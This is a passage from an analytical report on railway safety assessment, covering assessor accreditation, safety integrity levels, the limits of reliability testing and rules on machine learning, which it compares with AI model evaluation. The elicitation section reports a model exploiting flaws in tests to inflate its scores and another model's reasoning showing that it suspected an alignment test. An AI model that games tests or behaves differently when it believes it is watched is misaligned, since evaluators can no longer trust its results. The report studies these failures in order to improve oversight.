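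| Field | What the reviewing team must be able to do | How an accreditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Tell which steps in making a weapon are hard, and whether the tests cover them | Laboratory experience and an interview about a sample threat |
| Elicitation | Judge whether the testers brought out the model's best performance | A trial on a model whose abilities the accreditor already knows |
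| Test validity | Find refusals, leaked answers, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance | Review of a test report with planted errors |
| Study design | Judge whether the novice study had enough people and a fair comparison | Past studies or reviews |
| Risk assessment | Connect the results to realistic threats and state what remains uncertain | A sample of earlier reports |
| Management audit | Check that the developer followed its safety framework and tested the version it will release | Auditing experience and a witnessed audit |
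| Safe integration | Assess the model together with its filters, search tools and user checks | A witnessed assessment of a whole product |
| Security | Protect dangerous information and trade secrets | Inspection of premises and procedures |

The railway's technology field takes up several rows here because a biologist and a model tester have different skills. A biologist might accept the low scores without asking whether the model refused to answer some questions. If it did, the scores partly measure its safeguards and are weaker evidence of its biological knowledge. A model tester might not notice that the questions cover only textbook biology. As in rail, the team could divide the work, provided at least one member understood the whole claim.

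Elicitation is probably the hardest field to judge. OpenAI stresses the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. The computing budget also matters. In one set of cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A reviewer who saw only the result at 10 million tokens could seriously underestimate the model. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound.

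Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research had a different problem with GPT-5.5. It told the model that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. To notice this suspicion, a reviewer needs access to the model's reasoning and the skill to interpret it.

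The reviewing team should also check whether the developer's own testers are competent, as a railway assessor does. In this example, it would ask who wrote the biology questions, who graded the answers and whether those people had any experience of the relevant laboratory work.

### Would accreditation certify the wrong skills?

Some of these skills are changing so fast that an accreditor might end up testing the wrong ones. OpenAI's account supports this objection. Earlier evaluations often treated models as chatbots, with a question, an answer and a grade. Models now work through long tasks with tools, and the choice of harness can decide whether an ability appears. An accreditor still using a list of skills written for chatbots could approve people who cannot set up a test of an agent. OpenAI describes building good harnesses and elicitation methods as an open area of research. A reassuring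 result depends on this skill more than any other, and regulators would be more likely to trust that result if the assessor held an official certificate.

Rail's history is also a reason for caution. The regulation's accreditation rules applied from May 2015, but Jovicic did not submit the request for detailed competence lists until September 2018. Railways could manage with vague criteria for a few years because methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, were already well established. An AI scheme with equally vague criteria would have no such established methods for elicitation.

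But the objection applies to only part of the table. Biology, study design, auditing and the handling of secrets are established skills that an accreditor could test now. Even in rail, the European Union Agency for Railways lists many standards on methods of analysis only as examples, not requirements. An AI accreditor could likewise test elicitation by results and leave the method open. It could give the evaluator a model with a known ability that is hard to bring out, and check whether the evaluator finds it. The test is imperfect, because an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

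Recognition in rail can last up to five years, which is far too long for any approval for elicitation. A new trial every year would be more sensible. The railway agency also forbids accreditors to demand more detailed technical knowledge than its lists contain, which protects assessment bodies from arbitrary demands. Copying this rule in AI would do harm, because an accreditor could not ask about a new technique until someone had revised the list.

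Accreditation could also shrink a field that is already short of experts. Rail's exception for domestic changes suggests a way to avoid this. An evaluator without approval for elicitation could still review the biology or the novice study, as long as it disclosed in its report that it lacked that approval. Readers would then know not to treat its opinion as evidence that the developer had elicited the model's full abilities.

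## Setting a safety target with integrity levels

Even a competent, independent assessor needs a target to judge a system against. In railway signalling, the target is a maximum rate of dangerous failure for each safety function. That rate determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

### From a hazard to a level

The procedure comes from EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling. The 2018 edition divides the work between the railway and the supplier (NEN, 2018). The railway identifies the hazards, first from experience and checklists and then by working through what else could go wrong. A list of several hundred hazards is usually a sign of a badly run study, except on very large projects. For each hazard, the railway sets a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency per hour of operation it will accept. The supplier works out which functions could cause the hazard and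 how reliable each one must be. Both halves undergo independent safety assessment.

EN 50129 does not prescribe the tolerable rates. A railway may calculate them from the risk to people, derive them from the record of existing systems, or reach them by qualitative reasoning. How much risk is acceptable depends on national and international law.

The supplier then converts each hazard rate into a tolerable failure rate for each function. If only one function can cause the hazard, as when a set of points moves at the wrong time, the two rates are the same. If any of several functions could cause it alone, their rates must add up to no more than the hazard rate, so each function gets a stricter target than the hazard. Each function's rate determines its SIL.

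| SIL | Tolerable rate of dangerous failure, per hour and per function | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |

A function that is allowed to fail more often than this needs only Basic Integrity. SIL 4 is the highest level. If a function has to fail less than once in a billion hours, the supplier must either split it into independent parts or build it to SIL 4 and add some other protection.

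### A level crossing in numbers

The example is an automatic level crossing with flashing lights and barriers. The hazard is that a train arrives while road users have no warning at all. The figures below are invented, but the steps are standard.

Suppose the railway has 1,000 such crossings and will accept at most one collision from this cause in 100 years across all of them. It estimates that one in five occurrences of the hazard would end in a collision, since often no vehicle is near or the driver sees the train in time. It can therefore accept the hazard once in 20 years across the 1,000 crossings, or once in 20,000 crossing-years. That is once in about 175 million hours, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which the railway rounds down to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

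The hazard can occur if the crossing fails to detect the train, or if it detects the train but fails to warn road users. The supplier gives each function, detection and warning, half of the allowance, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which makes both SIL 4.

The supplier may be able to relax the warning function, because lights and barriers can protect road users separately. If they are independent, all warning disappears only when one fails while the other is already broken. For two items with the same failure rate, NEN gives an approximate formula for the combined rate:

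combined rate ≈ 2 × (failure rate)² × (time to detect a fault and make the system safe)

Suppose inspectors visit every six months, so a fault could go unnoticed for about 4,400 hours. If the lights and the barriers each fail 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the combined rate is 2 × (5 × 10⁻⁷)² × 4,400, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is within the allowance, and each of the two is now SIL 2 according to the table.

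The result depends heavily on how quickly a fault is detected. In the standard's example, two items that each fail once in 10,000 hours have a combined failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if the system catches every fault within an hour. If detection takes 1,000 hours, the combined rate is around 10⁻⁵ per hour, only about ten times lower than the rate for one item alone.

It also depends on the lights and barriers being independent, which the supplier has to demonstrate. They must work on different principles or use different technology, neither may rely on the other's output, and their development teams must be sufficiently separate. If one program commands both, a mistake in it can disable both, so that program stays at SIL 4. Running the same program on two computers protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program, because both computers will repeat it. Even when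 the two functions are independent, the supplier must carry out the shared stages, such as writing the overall requirements and validating the finished crossing, to SIL 4.

### A level belongs to a function

An integrity level applies to a function in a particular setting, though people in the industry talk about a "SIL 4 computer". *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where the train protection system's interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 but its door control is SIL 3. If one piece of equipment performs functions at different levels, the supplier must either build them all to the highest of those levels or show that the less critical ones cannot interfere with the others.

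The safety target depends on the setting. The crossing's rate followed from the number of crossings and the chance that a failure would lead to a collision. The same equipment might need a much lower integrity level on a farm track with two tractors a day. A supplier can get a product's generic safety case approved before any railway has done a risk analysis. The supplier's assumptions about the setting then become restrictions called application conditions. Each railway must respect these conditions and check that the product meets the rates from its own risk analysis.

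*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes a failure that followed a change of setting. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, whose designers had left some variables unprotected because they thought the values could not get too large. Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, and on its first flight in June 1996, one of those values caused an error that crashed both the main computer and its backup.

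### Random faults and prescribed methods

The rates in the table can be calculated only for random hardware failures. Engineers know roughly how often a relay or a chip fails, how it can fail and how long a fault takes to be detected, so they can calculate how often the equipment will fail dangerously. SIL 3 and 4 also require that no single random hardware fault be dangerous. Suppliers meet this requirement with two channels that must agree, with very fast fault detection, or with components that can fail only in harmless ways.

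No such calculation is possible for systematic failures, because component data cannot predict how many mistakes a team has made. NEN's text states that quantitative methods cannot assess this part of safety integrity. The SIL therefore also specifies the methods a supplier must use to avoid mistakes and limit their effects.

For software, CENELEC lists these methods in an annex to EN 50716 and grades each one. The supplier must use a "mandatory" method. It must also use a "highly recommended" method or document its reasons for choosing an alternative. "Recommended" methods are weaker suggestions that can form part of a package. The supplier must justify using a "not recommended" method. A dash means there is no recommendation either way. The following examples show how the demands increase.

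| Method | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the program into modules | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Follow design and coding standards | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Trace requirements through the project's documents | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Test each component by running it | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Write several different versions of a program | Recommended | Highly recommended |
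| Prove mathematically that a component is correct | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Test both outcomes of each decision in the code | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Recover from an error by returning to an earlier state | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Machine learning is also "not recommended" at all four levels.

The annex also lists approved combinations of methods. At SIL 1 or 2, for example, a supplier can check a component by measuring how much of the code its tests cover and adding either tests that run the code or static analysis, which examines the code without running it. At SIL 3 or 4, it needs the coverage measurement, tests that run the code, and either static analysis or a mathematical proof. If the supplier uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the supplier applied the methods correctly. The assessor may accept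 a different combination if the supplier can justify it.

CENELEC's software tables have one set of requirements for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another for SIL 3 and SIL 4. A function that moves from SIL 3 to SIL 4 is allowed to fail only a tenth as often, yet the list of software methods does not change. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each level's methods deliver that level's failure rate.

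### Why testing cannot confirm SIL 4

An alternative is to run the system and count failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, this probability would be e⁻³, or about 5%. After T hours without a failure, an observer can therefore be 95% confident that λ is below about 3/T.

To show that a function fails less than once in a hundred million hours, the upper limit for SIL 4, the railway would need 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, provided the software stayed unchanged throughout. Demonstrating the strictest failure rate in SIL 4 would take ten times as long.

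Even SIL 1 requires 300,000 hours without a failure. Schäbe and Braband apply this figure to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate very roughly that the machines had run for 50,000 hours without a failure by the day before the first incident, a sixth of what SIL 1 requires. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and staff needed practice before they could type that fast.

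Hours of service count only if the conditions of use are typical and someone records every failure and all the time in use. Schäbe and Braband also point out that a program with a corrected bug usually counts as a different product, so its hours must be counted from zero. The 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommended a million hours of operation, along with safety analysis and other evidence, for high confidence at SIL 3 and 4. By the 3/T rule, a million hours without failure supports a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets only SIL 1.

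Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method, Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts with no information and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million must, in effect, already believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

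Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini examined one command and control system that, by its 40th failure, had been tested for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it had been tested for 70 times the estimated average at that point. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

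Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They also extrapolated from the records of six experimental programs to estimate how long debugging would take to reach such a target. Finding the last necessary bug alone would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

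They allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs and that engineers can test quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests cannot run much faster than real use. But a system that receives one input a day, and takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the same target in 16 months. A level crossing is closer to this case. If one train passes every hour, a computer that simulated ten trains a second would cover 300 million hours of traffic in about a year.

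This makes testing more useful than the figure of 34,000 years suggests, at least for simple control logic. But the simulated trains must resemble real traffic, including its rare combinations of events, and each of the 300 million responses must be correctly judged safe or unsafe. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that the limit is then how far the test equipment can be trusted. Statistical methods have also improved. For example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents a cautious way to draw conclusions when test results may depend on one another. The method still requires randomly generated test cases and good testing practice.

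According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Do good methods prove a low failure rate?

If testing cannot confirm the rate, the case for SIL 4 software depends mainly on how the supplier developed it. Under EN 50129, a supplier that has followed the methods for an integrity level can leave systematic failures out of the calculation that shows a function meets its target. Schäbe and Braband, who work for an assessor and a signalling supplier respectively, say such standards are based on the assumption that the methods make systematic failures negligible compared with random ones.

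A standing objection is that little evidence supports this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a good record could support it. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them met their target, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. Few methods have even that record, because it requires showing that each of the ten systems met an extremely low failure rate.

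Mathematical proof and multiple versions of a program help, but they also have limits. A proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real railway. Separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a pair is less reliable than we would calculate by multiplying their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm by experiment that versions fail independently at such low rates, because the experiment would take as long as testing the whole system.

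In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could infer about a system's reliability from its being built to a SIL. The industry had decades of experience with these methods but had not collected the evidence to show how well they worked. It did not even record how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

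Defenders of the standards can reply that a SIL was never meant to be a measured failure rate for software. According to NEN's text, following the prescribed methods does not show that a function meets its numerical target, and meeting the target is not enough to achieve the SIL. The supplier needs both, along with proper quality and safety management. On this reading, the SIL keeps the effort spent on avoiding mistakes in proportion to the effort spent on making hardware reliable. That aim is sensible, but achieving it does not establish how often the software will fail.

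Littlewood and Strigini, who are among the main critics, offer a stronger reply. They argue that methods that prevent and remove mistakes are evidence that a program contains no dangerous mistakes at all. They call the probability of this the program's "probability of perfection". Over a long period, it can be more useful than a failure rate. Suppose 1,000 crossings run the same program for 30 years, or about 263 million hours. If the program fails at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour, the railway should expect two or three failures and has a 7% chance of none. If an assessor is justifiably 90% confident that the program is perfect, the chance of no failures is at least 90%.

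This approach can also guide design. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes systems whose structure lets the assessor calculate confidence with a simple formula. In the basic case, a complex channel performs the system's main function, and a second channel, simple enough that it might be perfect, protects against the first channel's failures. The chance that the whole system fails when needed is no more than the chance that the first channel fails multiplied by the chance that the second is imperfect. If the first fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 99% sure that the second is perfect, the chance of system failure is at most one in a million per demand.

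The reply changes what assessors should ask for but does not supply the missing data. An assessor still needs a reason to say 90% or 99%, and the standards do not explain how to get such a figure from the list of methods. A SIL is best read as a record of how strict the function's target was and how much care its makers took. Littlewood and Strigini think people should say openly when the evidence falls short of the target. They can then decide not to use the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less demanding target as a public decision about acceptable risk.

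### Three ways to accept a risk

EU railway law does not require every proposer to calculate a rate. Jovicic's diagram of the process shows that proposers can set aside hazards whose risk is broadly acceptable, as long as they record and justify the decision. For every other hazard, the proposer chooses one of three routes, and the assessment body is not allowed to dictate which.

The first is a **code of practice**, which must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry. If it is not widely recognised, the proposer must justify it to the assessment body. When the code meets these conditions and the proposer applies it, the law treats the risk as acceptable without further analysis. A proposer that departs from the code must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

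The second is comparison with a **similar reference system**, which must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval in the country concerned. Its functions, connections, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. The proposer can then adopt the reference system's safety requirements and analyse only the differences. The Ariane 5 failure shows why operating conditions matter as much as equipment.

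The third route, **explicit risk estimation**, can be qualitative or quantitative. For technical systems with electronics, the law sets out two standard design targets. A failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour is sufficient if the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, and 10⁻⁷ per hour is sufficient if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. The proposer must still control systematic failures with suitable methods, and may use a less demanding target if other barriers provide the same level of safety.

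An explicit estimate must also be robust, meaning that small changes in the assumptions should not significantly change the requirements. In the level-crossing example, the most doubtful figure is that one occurrence in five leads to a collision. If it were one in two, the allowance for each function would fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and if it were one in ten, the allowance would rise to 5.7 × 10⁻⁹. The requirement is SIL 4 in both cases, so the estimate is robust to these changes.

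The first two routes rely on existing railway experience, so they suit familiar technology. A design with no recognised code and no comparable system in service can use only the third route, where the proposer must estimate the risk without a record of past failures.

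## What rail standards say about machine learning

Machine learning puts a proposer in this position. Engineers train a machine-learning program on examples instead of writing its rules. To build one that reads signals, they might collect thousands of photographs labelled with the signal's colour and let an algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. CENELEC notes in EN 50716 that nobody has yet established good practice for checking such programs, so the proposer has no code of practice to follow. The proposer also has no reference system because, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, railways currently use AI only in functions that are not critical to safety.

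### "Not recommended" is not a ban

CENELEC's rule on machine learning is a single row in Table A.3 of EN 50716, which lists techniques for software architecture. The table marks item 13, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", as NR ("not recommended") at SIL 1 to 4. At Basic Integrity the entry is a dash, which means CENELEC takes no position.

A supplier may still use machine learning in a SIL 4 function if it explains its reasons in the software quality assurance plan or in a document the plan references. No approved combination of techniques includes machine learning, and for any other choice that the supplier can justify, CENELEC states only that the assessor "may find this acceptable". The annex does not describe what a convincing justification would contain, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same design.

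Item 13 is broader than the rule it replaced. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) points out that EN 50128 mentioned AI only as a way to predict and correct faults and to plan maintenance. IEC 61508 has a similar entry that discourages AI for fault correction at SIL 2 to 4. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that this entry does not cover AI that performs the control function itself. A railway supplier can no longer use that argument, because item 13 applies to AI in general.

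Other rules in EN 50716 may be a bigger obstacle to machine learning than item 13. At SIL 3 and 4, tracing requirements through the project's documents is mandatory, and a machine-learning project would struggle to do it. CENELEC does not let a supplier replace a mandatory technique, even with a justification.

### Four unsolved problems

EN 50716 is based on breaking system requirements down into software requirements, and those into an architecture and its components. If one requirement is to keep a set of points locked under a train, the verifier can find the code that does this.

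In a trained program, no particular piece of code corresponds to a requirement such as "never read red as green". The behaviour comes from all the program's internal numbers together, which the training algorithm set. This is CENELEC's main reason for caution. It regards much of the surrounding work as ordinary software engineering, including the untrained model, the training algorithm and the platform that runs the result. The usual rules apply to that work, but following them is not enough to show that the trained program is safe.

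CENELEC describes four problems in Annex C.3, which is non-binding guidance. It is not confident that any technique, existing or in development, can solve them.

The training data must be accurate and complete enough that the program is very unlikely to encounter a situation the data do not represent. Machine learning is useful mainly where engineers cannot write down the full requirements, so they have no list to check the data against.

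**Verifying the trained program** is difficult because nobody can tell how much of it the tests have covered. In ordinary software, a tester can record which branches of the code have run. A typical image-recognition network performs the same calculations on every photograph, so a single test can run all the code and still show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph. CENELEC adds that static analysis cannot make up for this lack of a coverage measure.

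The advantage of machine learning is that a program can handle cases its makers did not anticipate, but the validator must separately establish that it learned the right function. For example, a program meant to recognise red signals might have learned to recognise platforms instead if most of its training photographs of red signals were taken at stations.

**Adversarial inputs** are images altered slightly, sometimes invisibly to people, so that a program classifies them differently. CENELEC attributes programs' vulnerability to them partly to missing causality, since a program learns which image features tend to go with red but not what makes a signal red.

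### The draft amendment of 2026

In April 2026, CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment on AI, intended to clear up misunderstandings without changing the technical requirements. The draft still lists machine learning as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4 and repeats the four problems in nearly the same words. CENELEC explains that standards for AI in safety-critical fields are too immature to justify looser rules.

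The draft drops one sentence, saying that only industries without rigorous software verification were building AI into their products and processes. That claim had become hard to defend. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that aerospace and car engineers are already implementing AI models in safety-critical systems, under explicit requirements.

The draft's main clarification is that Table A.3 covers functions that run on the railway and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. A supplier could therefore use AI to help write an interlocking program that contains no machine learning itself. CENELEC's examples of what generative AI could do include writing code from a description in ordinary language, deriving test cases from requirements, drafting documentation and comparing test results with expected ones. Suppliers could use frontier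 models in signalling projects this way, even though the standard discourages machine learning in the signalling itself.

The rules for tools would still apply. EN 50716 sorts tools into three classes, which determine the evidence a supplier must provide. Model editors generally belong to T1. Provers and model checkers belong to T2 because they could miss a mistake, and code generators belong to T3 because they could introduce one. According to the draft, any of these classes can include AI.

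Cloud-based tools are also difficult because their makers keep changing them. CENELEC advises suppliers to record the versions of the models, data and outside services behind a tool, and to consider keeping local copies in case the maker discontinues it. This advice is sensible but hard to follow with a frontier model, because an interlocking may stay in service for decades, while developers replace their models every few months and don't let customers copy most of the leading ones.

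The draft also gives guidance on checking a tool's output, on staff competence and on keeping project roles independent. Those roles could become less independent if the implementer and the tester both rely on the same model. If the model misreads a requirement when writing the code, it may make the same mistake when writing the test, and the faulty code would then pass.

The enquiry, in which CENELEC's members comment and vote on a draft, closed on 26 June 2026. Amendments go through the same steps as full standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026), so a formal vote normally comes next. This vote may not be needed, because CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* announces that direct publication after a positive enquiry will become the default unless the committee makes technical changes. The forecast publication date is 25 April 2027. Until then,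 assessors work with the 2023 text.

### The EU AI Act and ISO's work

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, including requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. These requirements do not apply directly to railway signalling, so Lefebvre Renard and colleagues' statement that many railway applications are high-risk and must meet them is misleading for signalling. The Act's Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the high-risk requirements directly, but most of the Act does not apply directly to products under Section B laws, which include the rail interoperability directive, (EU) 2016/797. Instead, the Act amends that directive, as the Act's full title in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) indicates. The European Commission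 must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rail rules on AI safety components.

The EU revised the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The revision also changes the EU's aviation safety and machinery regulations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It does not amend the rail directive. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, reports that the revision moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also covers rail, and lets the Commission limit the Act where it overlaps with Section A laws. The high-risk obligations for Annex I products also start 12 months later, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay makes little difference to signalling, which does not face those obligations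 directly.

The AI Act therefore does not give a railway assessor a test for machine learning. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have come closer with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the report, lists three uses of AI that the report covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. EN 50716 discourages only the first. TR 5469 recommends protective architectures, robust training methods and monitoring during operation, but this is guidance that an assessor could not enforce. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe it as an interim document while ISO and IEC develop a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

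### The case for waiting

CENELEC's current position amounts to keeping machine learning out of safety functions until better methods exist. The accuracy targets for AI models support this. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that models typically aim for 80% to 99%. A program that is 99% accurate and makes one decision an hour is wrong about once every 100 hours, while even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Some errors are harmless, since reading a green signal as red only delays a train. But even if nine errors in ten were harmless, the program would still fail dangerously at 100 times the rate SIL 1 allows.

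CENELEC wants mature standards before it relaxes its rules, while Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom say engineers cannot show compliance until standards exist. If each side waits for the other, neither gains the experience it needs.

### Adding methods for machine learning

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want to eventually allow machine learning in safety functions, with additional methods covering robustness, the operational design domain and explainability.

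A program is robust if small changes to its input do not change its answer. Some methods can prove this for a given image. Suppose a program gives each colour a score and picks the highest, and its makers ensure that no score can change by more than *K* times the change in the image. If red leads green by *m*, then no change smaller than *m*/(2*K*) can make green score higher than red. When *m*/(2*K*) is too small, the system can switch to a slower method or ask a person.

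Researchers have developed ways to prove such properties of neural networks since at least 2017, so CENELEC's statement that static analysis cannot supplement testing looks too strong, at least for small networks. But a robustness proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same for similar images, so if the program misreads a red signal as green, the proof may show that it will misread similar images too.

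The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a program that inspects photographs of welds, for which experts specified an acceptable range of brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres. A system that reads railway signals might have limits on fog, glare and types of signal. These limits resemble the application conditions in a railway safety case, but the system also has to detect when it has left them. If the developers retrain the program to handle new conditions, they must also revise and recheck the domain, which is slow and expensive.

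Explainability is the weakest of the three. Many tools produce an explanation after the program has decided, for instance by highlighting the pixels that influenced it most. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that such explanations may not match the program's reasoning. They consider explanations safe to trust only when they come from models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees. Those models are poorly suited to interpreting photographs, which is one of the main reasons for using machine learning.

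### Training data as configuration data

Another approach builds on the way railways already control configuration data. A supplier can use the same interlocking program at many stations by loading data that describe each station's tracks, points and signals. A mistake in these data can be as dangerous as a mistake in the code, so CENELEC controls how suppliers prepare them. It requires functional testing at every safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 3 and 4, it also requires checklists and highly recommends a formal proof that the data are correct.

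Picard and colleagues, who come from aerospace, automotive and railway organisations, asked whether similar controls could work for training data. They concluded that the general approach applies, though with important differences. In their view, engineers should specify the quality of the data, control how people process it, and verify the result.

| | Configuration data for an interlocking | Training data for a signal reader |
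|---|---|---|
| Effect on behaviour | Adjusts behaviour that the code already describes | Largely determines the behaviour |
| Source of the data requirements | The function and its algorithm | Hard to derive, because the algorithm itself comes from the data |
| Test of completeness | Every signal and set of points in the area | A statistical criterion, because the possible images are endless |

They propose three documents to deal with these differences. The first contains general rules for any training data, such as a definition of "representative". The second sets requirements for one particular dataset, and the third explains how to check that the dataset meets them. Three experts would share the work, one on the application, one on the cameras or other sensors, and one on machine learning. The machine-learning expert's tasks include keeping training and test data apart, which is easy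 to get wrong with video because frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. If one is in the training data and the other in the test, the program can score well by memorizing the training frame.

Picard and colleagues applied the method to a camera system that reads signals in place of a driver. It must cope with varied weather and with signals that are damaged or partly hidden. The documents would improve assessment by giving an assessor something definite to inspect. Yet a representative dataset contains rare situations only as often as they occur. If a dangerous combination of glare and a damaged signal appears once in a million signals, a representative set of a million photographs will contain about one example. Engineers would have to add more examples deliberately, then correct for the imbalance when they estimate how often the program fails.

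The draft amendment excludes the production of application data from Table A.3, but the table still covers a trained signal reader because the reader performs its function while the train is running. Calling training data "configuration data" would therefore not exempt a supplier from item 13.

### Treating errors as random failures

Braband and Schäbe would assess a machine-learning program as a statistical model. Engineers can still set the control system's SIL in the usual way, because the safety analysis treats the system as a black box. The standards exclude systematic failures in ordinary software from the calculation of whether a system meets its target. But Braband and Schäbe argue that a trained program will always make some errors, and that these must count towards the allowance for random failures.

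Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. It is a SIL 1 function that acts on demand, so under IEC 61508 it may fail in at most one demand in ten. They allot half of this 10% to the hardware and half to the program. They then split the program's 5% equally between wrong classifications and the chance that the sample misled the engineers about the measurements.

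The calculation assumes that the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution. Engineers cannot make such a simple assumption about photographs. If they just counted errors, the same allowances would require about 150 test examples without a dangerous misreading. At SIL 4, where the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, they would need about 424,000 examples. For a signal reader, each example would have to be a separate encounter with a red signal, because frames from the same video are not independent tests. The hourly targets in EN 50129 are stricter still. If a train meets one red signal an hour, the 300 million failure-free hours needed for SIL 4 mean 300 million encounters without a dangerous misreading.

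The assessor would also have to examine the model, so Braband and Schäbe insist that the supplier disclose it. A good match between a model and its data is not enough. They illustrate this with four small datasets, constructed by the statistician Anscombe in 1973, that have almost identical summary statistics but look very different on a graph. A straight line suits one dataset and is wrong for another, and in each of the other two a single unusual point distorts the fitted line.

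Treating errors as random is reasonable only while conditions stay the same. A trained program normally gives the same answer for the same image, so the randomness comes from which images it receives. If a railway installs a new type of signal lamp, every train may misread it in the same way, which would be a systematic failure. Braband and Schäbe partly anticipate this objection. They require every copy of the program to operate in conditions similar to those of its training, and suggest safety rules that restrict where a railway may use the system.

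Braband and Schäbe leave the problem open and challenge other researchers to solve a simple case. The researchers must train any program they like to separate points on a plane that are already sorted into two classes, then produce a safety argument that meets a recognised standard. They must also explain how to check their assumptions in practice. Braband and Schäbe conclude that if nobody can do this for points on a plane, at least some kinds of AI should not be used in safety functions.

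### Putting a simpler system in charge

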